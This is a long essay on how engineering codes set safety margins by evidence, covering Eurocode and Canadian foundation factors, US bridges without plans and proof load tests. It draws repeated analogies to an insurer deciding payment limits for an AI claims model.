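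Ditlevsen still sees an urgent need for a standard probabilistic code. It would prescribe a single, prudently chosen format and the formal failure costs to use with it. He and Madsen liken this to materials testing, where results are comparable only if everyone uses the same test method.

Standardisation makes designs comparable, but the calculated probability then no longer predicts how often structures will fail. Ditlevsen and Madsen accept this. They regard the reliability model as a formal set of rules for ranking designs by safety, and remark that politicians often mistake its results for predicted frequencies. This weakens the proposal's promise to stop paying for strength that adds no safety. A designer can use the calculation to tell which of two beams is safer, but how much of the safer beam's strength is unnecessary depends partly on a convention.

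### Gross error

As the European codes arrived, with their greater reliance on partial factors, Thorburn and MacArthur (1993) argued in *Risk, Liability and QA in Construction Engineering* that the whole debate distracted from the main danger. They thought that adjusting the factors affects economy and how well a building serves its users, but that the greatest risk to the public comes from gross error, such as a load the designer forgot or reinforcement the builder left out. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* likewise attributes most structural failures, and most of the cost of the damage, to errors in planning, design, construction and use, and the rest to random variation in strength and load.

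The objection applies to calculated probabilities as much as to partial factors, since neither usually includes human error. *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability* tries to include it by giving each task a chance of going wrong and each check a chance of catching the mistake, but these chances are hard to estimate. *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) lists three studies that calculated the failure probability of buildings from human error, with results ranging from about 6 in a million to 9 in 100 per year.

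The Eurocodes leave gross errors to checking and inspection, which is sensible for an error such as a missing column, because no realistic factor would cover it. But the size of the margin matters for smaller errors. Suppose that a very uniform type of part has an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of only 5. A designer who uses the normal curve and a β of 3.8 may load it to 81. A safety factor of 1.5 on the characteristic value of 92 limits the load to 61. If a mistake on site removes a quarter of the strength, the average part can bear only 75, so it would probably fail under a load of 81 and survive under 61. The extra strength required by the safety factor is waste according to the calculation, but it protects against an error that the calculation leaves out.

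This is a good reason to remove safety margin slowly, even where it seems surplus. Beal, a consulting engineer, compares cutting safety factors to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff. Nobody knows where the edge is, and a code committee that has gone too far may find out only years later, after thousands of buildings have been built to the new rule.

### Calculated and observed failure rates

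Accurate calculated probabilities should match the record of actual collapses. Spyridis and Proske report in *Revised Comparison of Tunnel Collapse Frequencies and Tunnel Failure Probabilities* that many engineers reject this comparison in principle. Cautious assumptions raise the calculated figure, while hidden defects and gross errors raise the real one above what analysts calculate. The two figures also count different events, because a calculated failure usually means that one member exceeds one limit, which need not bring the building down.

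Proske and his co-authors have compared calculated failure probabilities with observed collapse rates anyway. For buildings, Proske and Schmid found a median calculated probability of about 11 in a million per year across 21 publications. The observed worldwide collapse rate was about a third of this, at 3.3 in a million per year. Both figures exclude earthquakes and floods. Proske (2019), in *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, found good agreement for bridges, and Spyridis and Proske report that the figures for dams and nuclear plants also correspond surprisingly well. Tunnels are the exception, as the calculated values differ widely from one another and from the observed record, in which 92% of collapses happened during construction.

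The agreement supports the calculations less than it appears to. Results for buildings range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million trillion per year, so a median of the right size is weak evidence about any particular building. Proske and Schmid caution that their 21 publications do not represent the building stock. If errors cause most collapses and most analysts leave errors out, the totals can match only if the calculations overstate failures from ordinary variation. Spyridis and Proske do describe influences in both directions that almost cancel out.

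Existing structures therefore probably have more strength in reserve than the calculations show. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so their real reserves remain unknown. An engineer who wants to remove surplus strength would need to know how large those reserves are.

### The compromise

Most codes have settled on partial factors that committees derive from probabilities and anchor to past practice. Ditlevsen says that calibrating to existing practice is, for now, the only practicable and politically reasonable way to choose a target. The two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest, since the fully probabilistic code that he and Madsen reprint takes its example targets from Danish practice, and Elishakoff's method also starts from an accepted factor.

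Anchoring also makes the allowed load depend less on the assumed curve. Suppose engineers have long allowed a load of 45 on the part whose strength has a standard deviation of 20, with good results. A committee that assumes the normal curve calculates a β of 2.75 for this practice, and one that assumes the lognormal curve calculates 3.93. Each uses its own figure as the target for a new part with the same average strength but a standard deviation of 15. The first committee allows a load of 59 and the second allows 55. With a fixed target of 3.8, the first would have allowed 43 and the second 56. Anchoring brings the loads closer together because each committee uses its curve twice, once to assess the old part and once to design the new one, and much of the error cancels.

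The cancellation is reliable only for new designs that resemble the old ones. Ditlevsen shows that an existing code produces a wide range of reliability levels, so the committee also has to decide which part of past practice to follow. Any level it picks may carry over some waste.

### Which side is right when data are scarce

The case for calculated probabilities is stronger for mass-produced parts with plenty of data, because the calculations can reveal weak designs that a single safety factor conceals. Safety factors are easier to defend when data are scarce, because a few dozen tests are enough to estimate the average and the 5% value reasonably well. Applying a factor of 1.5 to the 5% value gives a permitted load between 43 and 47 whichever of the three curves is right. Working from a target probability requires knowing about parts so weak that a few dozen tests will almost never include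 one. The designer therefore has to assume a curve, and the permitted load can be anywhere from 21 to 46 depending on which one is chosen.

The factor gives a stable answer, but the failure probability at the loads it permits could still be anywhere between 1 in 200 and 1 in 9,000, depending on the curve. Engineers can accept that range if many similar parts have survived with the same factor. Without such a record, a factor of 1.5 is a guess, and Elishakoff's phrase about theoretical ignorance describes it fairly.

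The insurer with only a few hundred closed claims has no such record. It can count how often the model overpays by a few hundred euros, but any probability it calculates for a ruinous payment will depend largely on the curve it assumes. It would do better to set the model's payment limit well below the errors it can count, though how far below is a matter of judgement.

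## Codes that set the margin by how much is known: Canadian foundations and European existing buildings

Some codes leave part of this judgement out of the individual engineer's hands. They grade how much the engineer knows and assign a factor to each grade, so that knowing less reduces the usable strength by a set amount. Canadian engineers use such a scheme for bridge foundations, and European engineers use another to check whether an existing building would survive an earthquake. Both have to rely on something they did not specify, either soil or a building whose drawings may be missing or wrong.

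### Three degrees of understanding

The 2014 edition of the Canadian Highway Bridge Design Code introduced the Canadian scheme. CSA Group, the standards organisation that publishes the code, describes a resistance factor that varies with how well the designer understands the site and the model, meaning the method for predicting how the ground will behave. Fenton and colleagues, who explained the new rules in 2016, distinguish three degrees of understanding. Understanding is low when the designer has only limited information, such as experience from nearby sites. It is typical when the designer has done the usual investigation of the site itself and used conventional prediction methods. It is high only when the investigation was extensive and the prediction methods are of demonstrated quality.

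The designer multiplies the calculated capacity of the foundation by the resistance factor. A smaller factor therefore means a larger margin, the reverse of the Eurocodes' partial factors for strength. These are some of the values in Fenton and colleagues' table:

| Check | Low | Typical | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow foundation, bearing capacity by calculation | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pile in compression, by calculation | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
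| Pile in compression, by static load test | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In a static load test, a crew installs a pile at the site and presses on it with a measured force to see how much it can take. Suppose that a pile has to carry a load of 1,000 kN, after the designer has applied the load factors. The capacity it needs on paper is the load divided by the resistance factor:

low understanding, by calculation: 1,000 / 0.35 = 2,857 kN

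high understanding, by load test: 1,000 / 0.70 = 1,429 kN.

The best-informed designer needs half the capacity of the worst-informed one. A thorough ground investigation without a load test reduces the requirement from 2,857 to 2,222 kN, and the load test accounts for the rest of the reduction. The code gives a better factor to a load test with low understanding than to a calculation with high understanding.

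### A separate factor for consequences

The resistance factor does not depend on how bad a failure would be. For that the code has a consequence factor, which also multiplies the capacity. It is 0.90 when the consequences of failure are high, 1.00 when they are typical and 1.15 when they are low. According to Fenton and colleagues, these correspond to target failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the structure's lifetime. The full check is

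consequence factor × resistance factor × calculated capacity ≥ factored load.

For a bridge with high failure consequences, the two piles above would need 3,175 and 1,587 kN.

The combined effect of the resistance and consequence factors is easiest to see for slopes and embankments, where engineers are used to overall safety factors. The Government of British Columbia's *Supplement to CHBDC S6:19 Section 6 Foundations and geotechnical systems*, issued in February 2025 for use with the 2019 edition, converts the two factors into a single safety factor. For permanent slopes, the resistance factors are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the safety factor is 1 divided by the product of the resistance and consequence factors.

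| Understanding | High consequence | Typical consequence | Low consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| Typical | 1.71 | 1.54 | 1.34 |
| High | 1.59 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

A well-understood slope above a vital road needs a safety factor of 1.59, about the same as the 1.54 needed for an ordinary slope with an ordinary investigation. Keeping separate factors for understanding and for the consequences of failure makes this trade-off visible. It also prevents the common mistake of treating a system as well understood because little would happen if it failed.

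### What counts as evidence

A designer who chooses the grade has an incentive to choose a high one. British Columbia's supplement limits that choice by listing the evidence each grade requires.

For a pile designed by calculation, low understanding means having data from boreholes that represent the project site as a whole. In each borehole, the crew counts the hammer blows needed to drive a sampling tube into the soil and describes the samples. Typical understanding requires the same kind of data at every pier and abutment. High understanding requires a better test at each of those locations, such as pushing an instrumented cone into the ground and measuring the resistance.

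Most of the requirements for load tests concern how closely the test pile resembles the piles that will carry the bridge. At low understanding, a test pile of similar size and length is enough. At typical understanding, the crew must also install it by the same method. High understanding requires instruments at several points along the pile, and two test piles instead of one if the piers are more than 500 metres apart. At every grade, the designer uses soil data to extend the result to piers without a test pile.

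The designer must choose a factor based on the information available at the time of design. A plan to test a pile during construction does not justify a higher factor, but the designer may use one after the test is done.

For slopes, high understanding requires at least two boreholes or cone tests along the slope, laboratory tests of the soil's strength, and groundwater levels measured on site instead of inferred. The soil must also vary little from place to place, which a client cannot achieve by paying for more tests. Where the soil changes every few metres, more boreholes will improve the estimate, but the supplement does not allow the top grade however many there are.

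### Where the factors came from

*Considerations for Resistance Factor Calibration in the National Building Code of Canada*, by Naghibi and Fenton, reports that the bridge code's factors were calibrated with probabilistic models. Fenton's group has developed a calibration method that explicitly accounts for uncertainty about the ground. A computer generates an artificial site whose soil strength varies from point to point. The researchers sample the soil at one spot, as a borehole would, and use that sample and a trial resistance factor to size a foundation. They then simulate loading the foundation on the full site, including its soft patches. They repeat this thousands of times and check whether the share of failures meets the target. The further the sample is from the foundation, the less it reveals about the soil underneath, and the smaller the factor has to be.

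The building codes' formula gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty each grade represents. If the calculated capacity is right on average, the scatter is lognormal, and strength has the Eurocodes' sensitivity factor of 0.8, then a β of 3.5 requires a resistance factor of about exp(−2.8V), where V is the coefficient of variation. For shallow foundations, a factor of 0.45 then corresponds to a V of about 29%, and 0.60 to about 18%. For piles, V ranges from about 37% at a factor of 0.35 to 13% at 0.70.

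Past practice also influenced the result. The British Columbia supplement states that the resistance factors for slopes are meant to achieve the safety factors in its table. The middle value, 1.54, is close to the 1.5 that geotechnical engineers have long used for permanent slopes, so the grades are spread around a level of safety that engineers already trusted.

Such a calibration does not transfer easily to other codes. Canada's building code covers foundations on the same soils, and engineers calculate their capacity with much the same formulas. But Naghibi and Fenton conclude that the bridge factors need recalculating before the building code can use them, because the building code has different load factors, a different design life and a different target reliability.

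### Paying for information

The scheme gives the client a reason to pay for an investigation. Suppose a bridge pier carries a factored load of 20,000 kN on piles with a calculated capacity of 2,000 kN each. With a resistance factor of 0.35, the designer needs 29 piles. If a load test confirms the capacity and the level of understanding is high, the factor is 0.70 and 15 piles are enough. The client can compare the price of the boreholes and the test with the price of the 14 piles saved. On a footbridge with four piles, the test would probably cost more than it saves, so the client can reasonably accept the larger margin.

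The test may also show that the pile is much weaker than calculated. The higher factor applies to the measured capacity, so if the pile fails at 1,200 kN, the designer needs 24 piles, which is still fewer than 29.

The current edition of CSA Group's *Canadian Highway Bridge Design Code* (2025) still combines a resistance factor for uncertainty with a consequence factor for severity. According to its preface, the committee also updated the provisions for deep and shallow foundations and wrote new ones for embankments, so designers should take their numbers from this edition and not assume that the 2014 numbers still apply.

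### Knowledge levels in Eurocode 8

A foundation designer who knows little about the ground can add piles. An engineer assessing an existing building must judge whether the structure is already adequate, and a larger margin may mean the owner has to strengthen the building or stop using it.

Part 3 of Eurocode 8, the European standard for earthquake design, covers such assessments. The 2005 edition sorts the available information into three categories. Geometry means the layout and dimensions of the structure, and materials means the strength of the concrete and steel. The third category, details, covers things such as how many reinforcing bars a column contains and how far they overlap. The engineer then assigns the building one of three knowledge levels, and divides the average strength of the materials by the matching confidence factor:

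| Knowledge level | Confidence factor | Usable strength of concrete that averages 20 MPa in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.35 | 14.8 MPa |
| Normal | 1.20 | 16.7 MPa |
| Full | 1.00 | 20.0 MPa |

The category with the least information sets the level for the whole building, so even many concrete tests won't raise the level if nobody knows how the reinforcing bars are arranged.

For failures that happen suddenly, such as a column shearing through, the engineer also applies the ordinary partial factors for materials. When engineers use a simple linear analysis to calculate the shear force on a column, they must multiply the tested material strength by the confidence factor instead of dividing by it, because the material may be stronger than the tests suggest. A column whose bars are stronger than expected can take more bending before it yields, which puts a larger shear force on it, and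 it may then fail suddenly in shear instead of bending gradually.

### A correction in the wrong place

In *Second generation Eurocode 8 Part 3*, a presentation on the revision of the standard, Franchin (2021) describes the confidence factors as based on judgement. He also points out that the knowledge level depends on geometry, details and materials, while the factor applies only to materials.

As a result, the correction may not cover the actual error. Suppose that the steel hoops around a column's main bars contribute 200 kN to its shear strength when spaced 150 mm apart, as was usual for this type of building. Nobody has opened up the column to check, so knowledge is limited. The engineer divides by the confidence factor of 1.35 and the partial factor of 1.15 for reinforcing steel, and relies on 129 kN. If the builder in fact spaced the hoops 300 mm apart, they contribute only 100 kN,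 and the margin is too small to cover the error. In another building where the hoops were spaced as the engineer assumed, the same rule would reduce the strength of the steel even if a laboratory had tested it thoroughly.

No one deliberately set the resulting level of safety, either. *A general model of resistance partial factors for seismic assessment and retrofit*, which proposed a replacement for the confidence factors, calls the safety provided by an earlier code "implicit, uncontrolled".

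Franchin reports that engineers have assessed and retrofitted thousands of buildings under the 2005 rules over more than 15 years, and that this experience increased confidence in the methods of analysis and showed that engineers should look for information where it matters most. But this record is weaker than the one behind Europe's snow and wind factors, because roofs carry snow every winter, whereas most buildings never experience the earthquake they are assessed for. Franchin himself considers judgements from past performance not really useful for earthquakes. The assessments can show that the rules are workable, but they provide little evidence that 1.35 is large enough.

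### Adding the formula's own error

The revision replaces the single knowledge level with three, one each for geometry, details and materials. In the 2020 draft that Franchin presents, the levels can also differ between parts of the building if the engineer first does a preliminary analysis to find the critical members. The owner can then pay to open up only those members.

The engineer calculates each member's resistance from average properties, without reducing them first, and divides the result by one factor, γ. The resistance might be a shear force, or the angle through which the end of a column can rotate before it fails. The factor comes from

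γ = exp(k·σ_total)

σ_total = √(σ_model² + Σ(cᵢ·sᵢ)²).

Here σ_model is the scatter of the formula's predictions against laboratory tests. Each sᵢ is the uncertainty of one input, such as the concrete strength or the amount of steel, including the uncertainty from testing only a few samples. The sensitivity cᵢ is the percentage by which the resistance changes when that input changes by 1%. The constant k is the number of standard deviations between the middle estimate and the lower, usable value.

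This corrects the fault in the old rule, because ignorance about the hoops now affects the resistance in proportion to how much the hoops matter to it. Three levels in each of three categories give 27 combinations for every formula. Franchin found that one category usually dominates, so the draft gives only three factors per formula, one for each level in that category.

His example is the rotation capacity of a rectangular concrete member with ribbed bars that overlap too little, for which the dominant category is details. The factor is 1.67 at the lowest knowledge level, 1.62 at the middle one and 1.57 at the highest. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raises the usable capacity by about 6%, whereas moving from limited to full knowledge under the 2005 rules raised the usable material strength by 35%.

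### Why better documents help so little

This is because the total is the square root of a sum of squares, so a large term dominates it and reducing a smaller one changes it very little. The large term here is the error in formulas for how far a member can rotate before it fails. Franchin shows scatters of 35% and 42% between prediction and test.

The following values are illustrative, chosen to reproduce his example. They assume a σ_model of 0.40 and a k of 1.1.

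| Knowledge of details | Uncertainty from the inputs | σ_total | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1.67 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.44 | 1.62 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.57 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.40 | 1.55 |

Even an engineer with complete and accurate drawings could not reduce the factor below 1.55. But if researchers halved the formula's error to 0.20, an engineer with the poorest knowledge would need a factor of only 1.41. Documents become more valuable as the formula improves. With a formula error of 0.10, the same improvement from low to high knowledge would reduce the factor from 1.33 to 1.17.

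This explains much of the contrast with the Canadian piles, where the factor doubles. A drawing or a borehole improves the inputs to a formula but doesn't reduce the formula's own error. A load test measures a pile's capacity directly, which removes most of that error and leaves mainly the difference between the tested pile and its neighbours. Engineers can seldom do the same for a building, because loading a column until it fails would destroy the structure they want to keep.

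Drawings are still useful because they can change the estimate itself, whereas the factor covers only the uncertainty around it. An engineer who learns that the hoops are 300 mm apart will reduce their estimated contribution from 200 to 100 kN, which matters far more than a change in the factor from 1.67 to 1.57. But good documents mostly don't justify a much smaller margin once the engineer has used everything in them.

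### From the draft to the final standard

The draft introduced a new formula but kept the existing level of safety. Franchin puts "calibration" in quotation marks because, for the time being, it meant choosing values that matched the resistance implied by the 2005 edition. The new factors therefore rest on the same judgement as the old ones. *A general model of resistance partial factors for seismic assessment and retrofit* presents this as one of two options; the other is to aim for a new and consistent level of safety. It adds that reaching a target level requires choosing the factors for resistance and earthquake load together.

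The final standard appeared in September 2025. BSI's *Eurocode 8* (2025), the British edition, lists among the main changes that knowledge levels now follow the three criteria of geometry, materials and detailing. It also lists factors that depend on the knowledge level and are "calibrated for a target reliability", a stronger claim than Franchin made for the draft. The values of 1.67 to 1.57 come from the draft, and the final standard lets countries make their own choices in several clauses, including some on verifying concrete members. The example is therefore good evidence of how the formula behaves, but not of which factor an engineer should use today.

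The standard acknowledges that the factors do not cover everything. Its introduction warns that a low probability of failure remains even when an engineer has followed every provision. It also states that qualitative checks for major structural defects are very important and that the calculations should not discourage them. Assigning a knowledge level will not reveal a gross error such as a missing wall or a badly connected floor, so someone has to look for it.

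Most engineers will not have used the new rules yet. In the UK, BSI treats the 2005 edition as the applicable standard until the first generation of Eurocodes is withdrawn in 2028, unless an authority or a project specifies otherwise. The text is also still changing. *EN 1998-3:2025/prA1* (2026), a draft amendment from the European standards committee CEN, was open for public comment from June to August 2026. BSI says it is meant to make the Eurocodes consistent with one another and to correct editorial and technical points raised during the formal vote on the standard.

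### What a grading by knowledge needs

An insurer could easily write its own version of these tables, for example by defining three degrees of understanding for a purchased claims model and allowing larger payments without review at each higher degree. Such a table would be more than a formality only under certain conditions, which the two codes meet to different extents.

The grades have to reflect evidence that someone else can check. British Columbia's benchmarks would apply fairly directly to AI models. A trial on closed claims would count only once it had been run, not if it were planned for after launch. The trial would have to use the version, tools and instructions that will handle real claims, just as the crew must install the test pile in the same way as the others. Some kinds of claim may vary so much that no number of trials would justify the top grade.

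Each piece of evidence should also affect the margin only as far as it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A grading that relied on the developer's documentation would break this rule. The parameter count, maximum input size and training data sources are inputs, like a building's drawings, but nobody has a formula that turns them into an error rate on water damage claims. Even benchmark scores predict that rate only loosely. The equivalent of σ_model is therefore large, and nobody has measured it. An insurer that substantially relaxed its limits because a developer had published a longer system card would repeat the mistake of the 2005 Eurocode. A trial on the insurer's own claims is closer to a load test, and should account for most of any reduction in the margin.

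The hardest condition to meet is having a trustworthy value for the ordinary case. Canadian engineers could set factors for low and high understanding because long experience with foundations and slopes had already given them a good idea of what typical understanding required. The Eurocode draft could at least be matched to the 2005 edition. An insurer has no such starting point. It could decide that a thoroughly tested model deserves twice the payment limit of a poorly tested one, as the Canadian code does for piles, and still not know whether the higher limit should be €500 or €5,000.

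## Bridges without plans in the United States

The loads a structure has carried over years of use can also supply a starting value. American bridge engineers often rely on this because many of their bridges have no drawings. Lequesne and Collins surveyed state transportation departments for *Load Rating Reinforced Concrete Bridges without Plans* (2020), and the 18 that gave figures reported over 25,000 bridges without plans. If the other states are similar, the national total is near 70,000. About 70% of the reported bridges are concrete bridges or culverts. The National Academies' *Load Rating of Bridges and Culverts with Missing or Incomplete As-Built Information* (2022) also counts bridges with incomplete plans, and gives a very rough estimate of 58,600 to 111,700 out of about 617,000 bridges.

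The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) requires states to load rate every bridge, which means working out how heavy a vehicle it can safely carry. Andrawes, Colombani and colleagues (2024) give the usual formula in *Load Rating of Reinforced Concrete Slab Bridges Using Field Testing*. Without its load factors and its allowance for the bouncing of moving vehicles, it is

rating factor = (strength − effect of the bridge's own weight) / effect of the vehicle.

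If the rating factor for a legal truck is below 1, the owner normally has to post a weight limit.

Engineers can measure the beams of a steel or timber bridge on site and calculate its strength from them. The strength of a concrete bridge depends mainly on the steel inside it, and *Load Rating Bridges with No As-Built Plans or Non-Engineered Bridges* (Jáuregui, Newtson and colleagues, 2015) describes finding the position and size of that steel as a major challenge. Engineers can find the strength of the concrete by drilling out a core and crushing it, but that strength has little effect on how much bending a slab can take.

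### The rule for bridges with a clean record

Nearly all states use the *Manual for Bridge Evaluation*, published by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. The manual has a rule for concrete bridges with unknown details, which the National Academies quote in full. The owner need not post a weight limit if the bridge has carried normal traffic for "an appreciable period" and shows no distress, but must keep inspecting it regularly. Missing drawings alone therefore do not increase the safety margin, whereas they would under the knowledge levels of Eurocode 8.

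The manual doesn't define an appreciable period. Oregon requires 20 years. Texas requires only four, but *Assumed Load Ratings*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), adds several conditions. Traffic must have been unrestricted during those years, and the bridge must show no significant distress. For a simple span, the length may be no more than about 20 times the depth of the main members. The slab thickness and the concrete cover over any exposed bars must match the specifications of the period, and the bridge must look like the work of a competent builder. The conditions on proportions and workmanship help exclude badly designed or built bridges, whose faults four years of traffic might not expose.

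If the bridge is also in good enough condition, the engineer assumes it can carry a standard 36-ton truck at the "operating" level and a 27-ton truck at the "inventory" level. According to FHWA's *Advances in State Bridge Load Rating Processes and Practices* (2024), the inventory level corresponds to the reliability of a new design and the operating level to a lower reliability.

Some states reduce the rating when a bridge is deteriorating. Oregon multiplies it by 0.50 if the bridge's condition is poor, 0.25 if serious and 0.12 if critical. Lequesne and Collins find it reasonable to tie the rating to condition, but report that the basis for these numbers is unknown.

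Two studies offer some evidence on how well such assigned ratings work. In the first, described by the National Academies, researchers scanned the steel in 23 slab bridges in New Mexico and calculated ratings from the scans. Idaho's procedure assigned ratings that were on average 35% lower than the calculated ones, and Oregon's assigned ratings 30% lower, so both were cautious for these bridges. The second study trained statistical models on federal bridge records and applied them to more than 5,000 concrete slab bridges without plans. The models predicted that 8.4% of the bridges with a weight limit did not need one, and that 17% of those without a limit needed further investigation. Although these are predictions rather than test results, they suggest that a rule can be cautious on average and still miss weak bridges.

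### Assumed designs and scans

An engineer can also assume that a bridge meets the design standard of its period. California did this for a 1968 bridge over railway tracks in San Francisco. After an inspection found no deterioration, the engineer looked up the design truck of that period and assumed that the bridge was just strong enough to carry it, which means a rating factor of 1.0. The engineer then rated other vehicles by how much bending they cause compared with the design truck. A truck that causes 25% more bending would get a rating factor of 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.80.

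Lequesne and Collins expect this method to be conservative, because older designs tended to have more reserve strength. The method still depends on the builder having followed the standard. They advise against assuming how much steel a bridge contains, because the usual practice of the time is no evidence that the builder installed every bar.

Scanning can replace some of these assumptions. The most common instrument, a covermeter, detects steel magnetically. Lequesne and Collins's earlier report, *Synthesis of Rating Methodologies for Concrete Bridges without Plans* (2019), notes that in good conditions a covermeter can estimate a bar's diameter to within one standard size, but typically cannot detect a second layer of bars behind the first. Radar shows where the bars are but usually not how thick they are.

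For a small bridge in Ludlow, Massachusetts, consultants used radar to find the steel bars, then chipped away concrete in a few places to measure them. Their first calculation gave the top slab a comfortable rating factor of 3.44 but the walls only 0.37. That calculation assumed the slab and walls were rigidly joined, but the radar had found no bars tying the corners together. When the consultants recalculated with hinged corners, the bridge passed for every legal truck. As with the European buildings, the result depended on both the steel and the model of how the structure behaves.

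### A load test in Florida

Engineers can run a proof load test without knowing the properties of the steel. They put more weight on the bridge than they expect it to carry in service and watch how it responds.

The National Academies document a test on a bridge over the Hillsboro Canal in Florida, which has three spans of about 25 feet and dates from around the mid-1960s. The state's engineers wanted to know whether it could carry all legal trucks and a particular crane. They measured the load by the bending it causes, in kip-feet (a kip is a force of 1,000 pounds). The most demanding legal truck causes 271.6 kip-feet when standing still. The engineers added 33% for the effect of movement and multiplied by the manual's proof factor of 1.4:

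271.6 × 1.33 × 1.4 ≈ 506 kip-feet.

The engineers loaded two trucks with 12 concrete blocks each, at about a ton per block, and parked them at the critical positions. They then added six blocks per truck at a time, up to 42, while gauges under the bridge measured how far the concrete stretched. They would have stopped if the stretching had ceased to be proportional to the load, because the bridge would no longer have been behaving elastically. It was still proportional at the final load of 499.7 kip-feet. This was slightly below the required 506, but the manual allows a factor of 1.3 on roads with little truck traffic, which lowered the requirement to about 470.

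The rating factor is the load reached, divided by the proof factor times the effect of the vehicle. For the crane, which causes 329.3 kip-feet including movement, the engineers used the full 1.4:

499.7 / (1.4 × 329.3) = 1.08.

The rating for the most demanding legal truck was almost exactly 1. According to Andrawes and colleagues, the manual also applies a factor of 0.88 to the result if distress stops a test early. If distress had stopped the Florida test at 400 kip-feet, the rating for the legal truck would have been about 0.70, and the bridge would have needed a weight limit.

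Michigan allows unusually heavy trucks, and its engineers have used proof loads of about twice the legal limit. Nowak's *Proof Load Testing in Michigan* reports that the engineers borrowed M-60 tanks from the National Guard because ordinary vehicles could not easily supply that much weight. One such test raised the rating factor of a 77-year-old concrete bridge without plans from 0.79 to 1.24.

Tests can also lower a rating. New Mexico had rated one bridge at 1.30 from historical information and posted no weight limit. After a proof test produced a rating of 0.81, the state posted a limit. The two figures are for different trucks, and the engineers ended the test before the concrete cracked, so 0.81 does not mean the bridge was close to collapse. But the test showed that the joints that share load between neighbouring beams did not work properly under heavier loads, a problem that was not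 in the bridge's record.

Despite these advantages, only eight of the 44 states that answered the National Academies' question had ever proof tested a bridge with missing information. Some of the others cited the cost, their lack of experience and the difficulty of getting enough weight onto the bridge. For most concrete bridges without plans, states therefore rely on the bridge's record and an engineer's judgement.

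### What a clean record proves

Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n is above 30. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. If an insurer's model proposed the right payment on 300 closed claims, the insurer could rule out only error rates above 1%. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 100 wrong payments per 10,000 claims.

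The bound is also weak for a single bridge. If each year counts as a trial, 50 years without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 6% a year. Texas requires four years, which is too few for the shortcut, and the exact formula gives a bound of 53% a year. The Eurocode target for an ordinary building is about 1.3 in a million a year.

Counting every truck as a separate trial would make the bound much lower than the evidence supports, because the trucks all cross the same bridge. If it carries a 20-ton truck on Monday, an identical truck on Tuesday adds almost no information about its strength. Pooling the records of many similar bridges would help more. A thousand bridges with 50 years each without a collapse would lower the bound to 6 in 100,000 per year, but that bound would apply only to the average bridge in the group, and only if the records didn't leave out bridges that had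 already collapsed.

The better argument for the rule combines the record with what engineers already know about similar bridges. They start from a probability curve for the strength of such a bridge. Every load the bridge carries safely rules out strengths below that load, which cuts off the weak end of the curve. Lequesne and Collins cite a calculation for a well-maintained concrete bridge in which the failure probability falls from about 0.006 at construction to 0.001 after 50 years of service. That calculation depends on the original curve, which engineers could not have drawn without experience of other bridges.

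### Heavier loads and later decay

A record of ordinary traffic gives direct evidence only up to the heaviest load so far. Suppose truck weights on a road follow a bell curve with an average of 20 tons and a standard deviation of 5 tons. Only about one truck in 32,000 would weigh more than 40 tons, so a record of 10,000 clean crossings would probably not include one. A single proof test can apply a load that heavy. It can also exceed any load the owner intends to allow, which demonstrates a safety factor directly. The traffic record demonstrates a safety factor of only 1 for the heaviest load it includes.

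A record also does not show how long the bridge will stay strong. Corrosion may have weakened the steel since it carried last year's trucks. If a bridge is prone to fatigue, every crossing uses up some of its life, so a long record may mean that it is closer to failing. Lequesne and Collins therefore advise against relying on the record alone if the bridge has fatigue-prone details or critical deterioration, or if engineers expect heavier traffic. A proof test also shows only the bridge's condition on the day of the test, which is one reason for regular inspections.

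The rule therefore depends on the bridge and its traffic staying much the same, and the traffic has not always done so. The FHWA cites newer types of short, heavy truck that the older standard vehicles do not represent, and emergency vehicles that a federal law now requires engineers to consider. The National Academies leave open whether the methods for bridges without plans still work for the newer trucks, although some bridges may already have carried enough of these trucks to show that they can bear them. Texas extends its assumed rating to both kinds of vehicle, even though four years of traffic on a quiet road may have included neither.

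The FHWA is stricter about bridges whose design records survive. It lets engineers assign these bridges a rating without a new calculation only if they meet five conditions, including that no change in the loads or the structure has reduced the rating below the design level. If a bridge stops meeting any of them, its assigned rating is no longer valid.

When a supplier updates an AI model, the insurer's record of clean trials no longer applies to the system it is using. The new version may fail on claims that the old one handled correctly, and the insurer cannot find the change by inspecting the model, the way an engineer might find rust or a crack in a bridge. Unless the insurer can keep the old version, it has to start counting clean trials again.

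## Software of unknown provenance in medical devices and industrial control

Makers of medical devices and industrial control systems also rely on software they did not build, which the supplier may update. Their standards set numerical margins for hardware but mostly not for software.

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe. A note in the final draft of the first edition's second part (IEC, 1999) recommends a derating factor of 0.67 for components. Derating means running a component below its measured capacity so that it fails less often. A resistor rated at 3 watts would carry about 2, a safety factor of 1.5.

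Derating works for resistors because they differ from one another and last longer under a lighter load. Copies of a program are identical, so if one infusion pump miscalculates the dose for patients under 3 kilograms, every pump running that version will too, and using the pumps less would not remove the fault. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* calls such failures systematic and traces them to errors in specification, design, installation and use. IEC 61508 controls them mainly by prescribing how engineers develop and check the software.

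Software has a failure rate in one sense. If an infusion pump miscalculates the dose for patients who weigh less than 3 kilograms, and one patient in 10,000 weighs that little, the pump gives a wrong dose about once in 10,000 uses. A manufacturer could try to measure that rate by testing and then require a safety margin on it.

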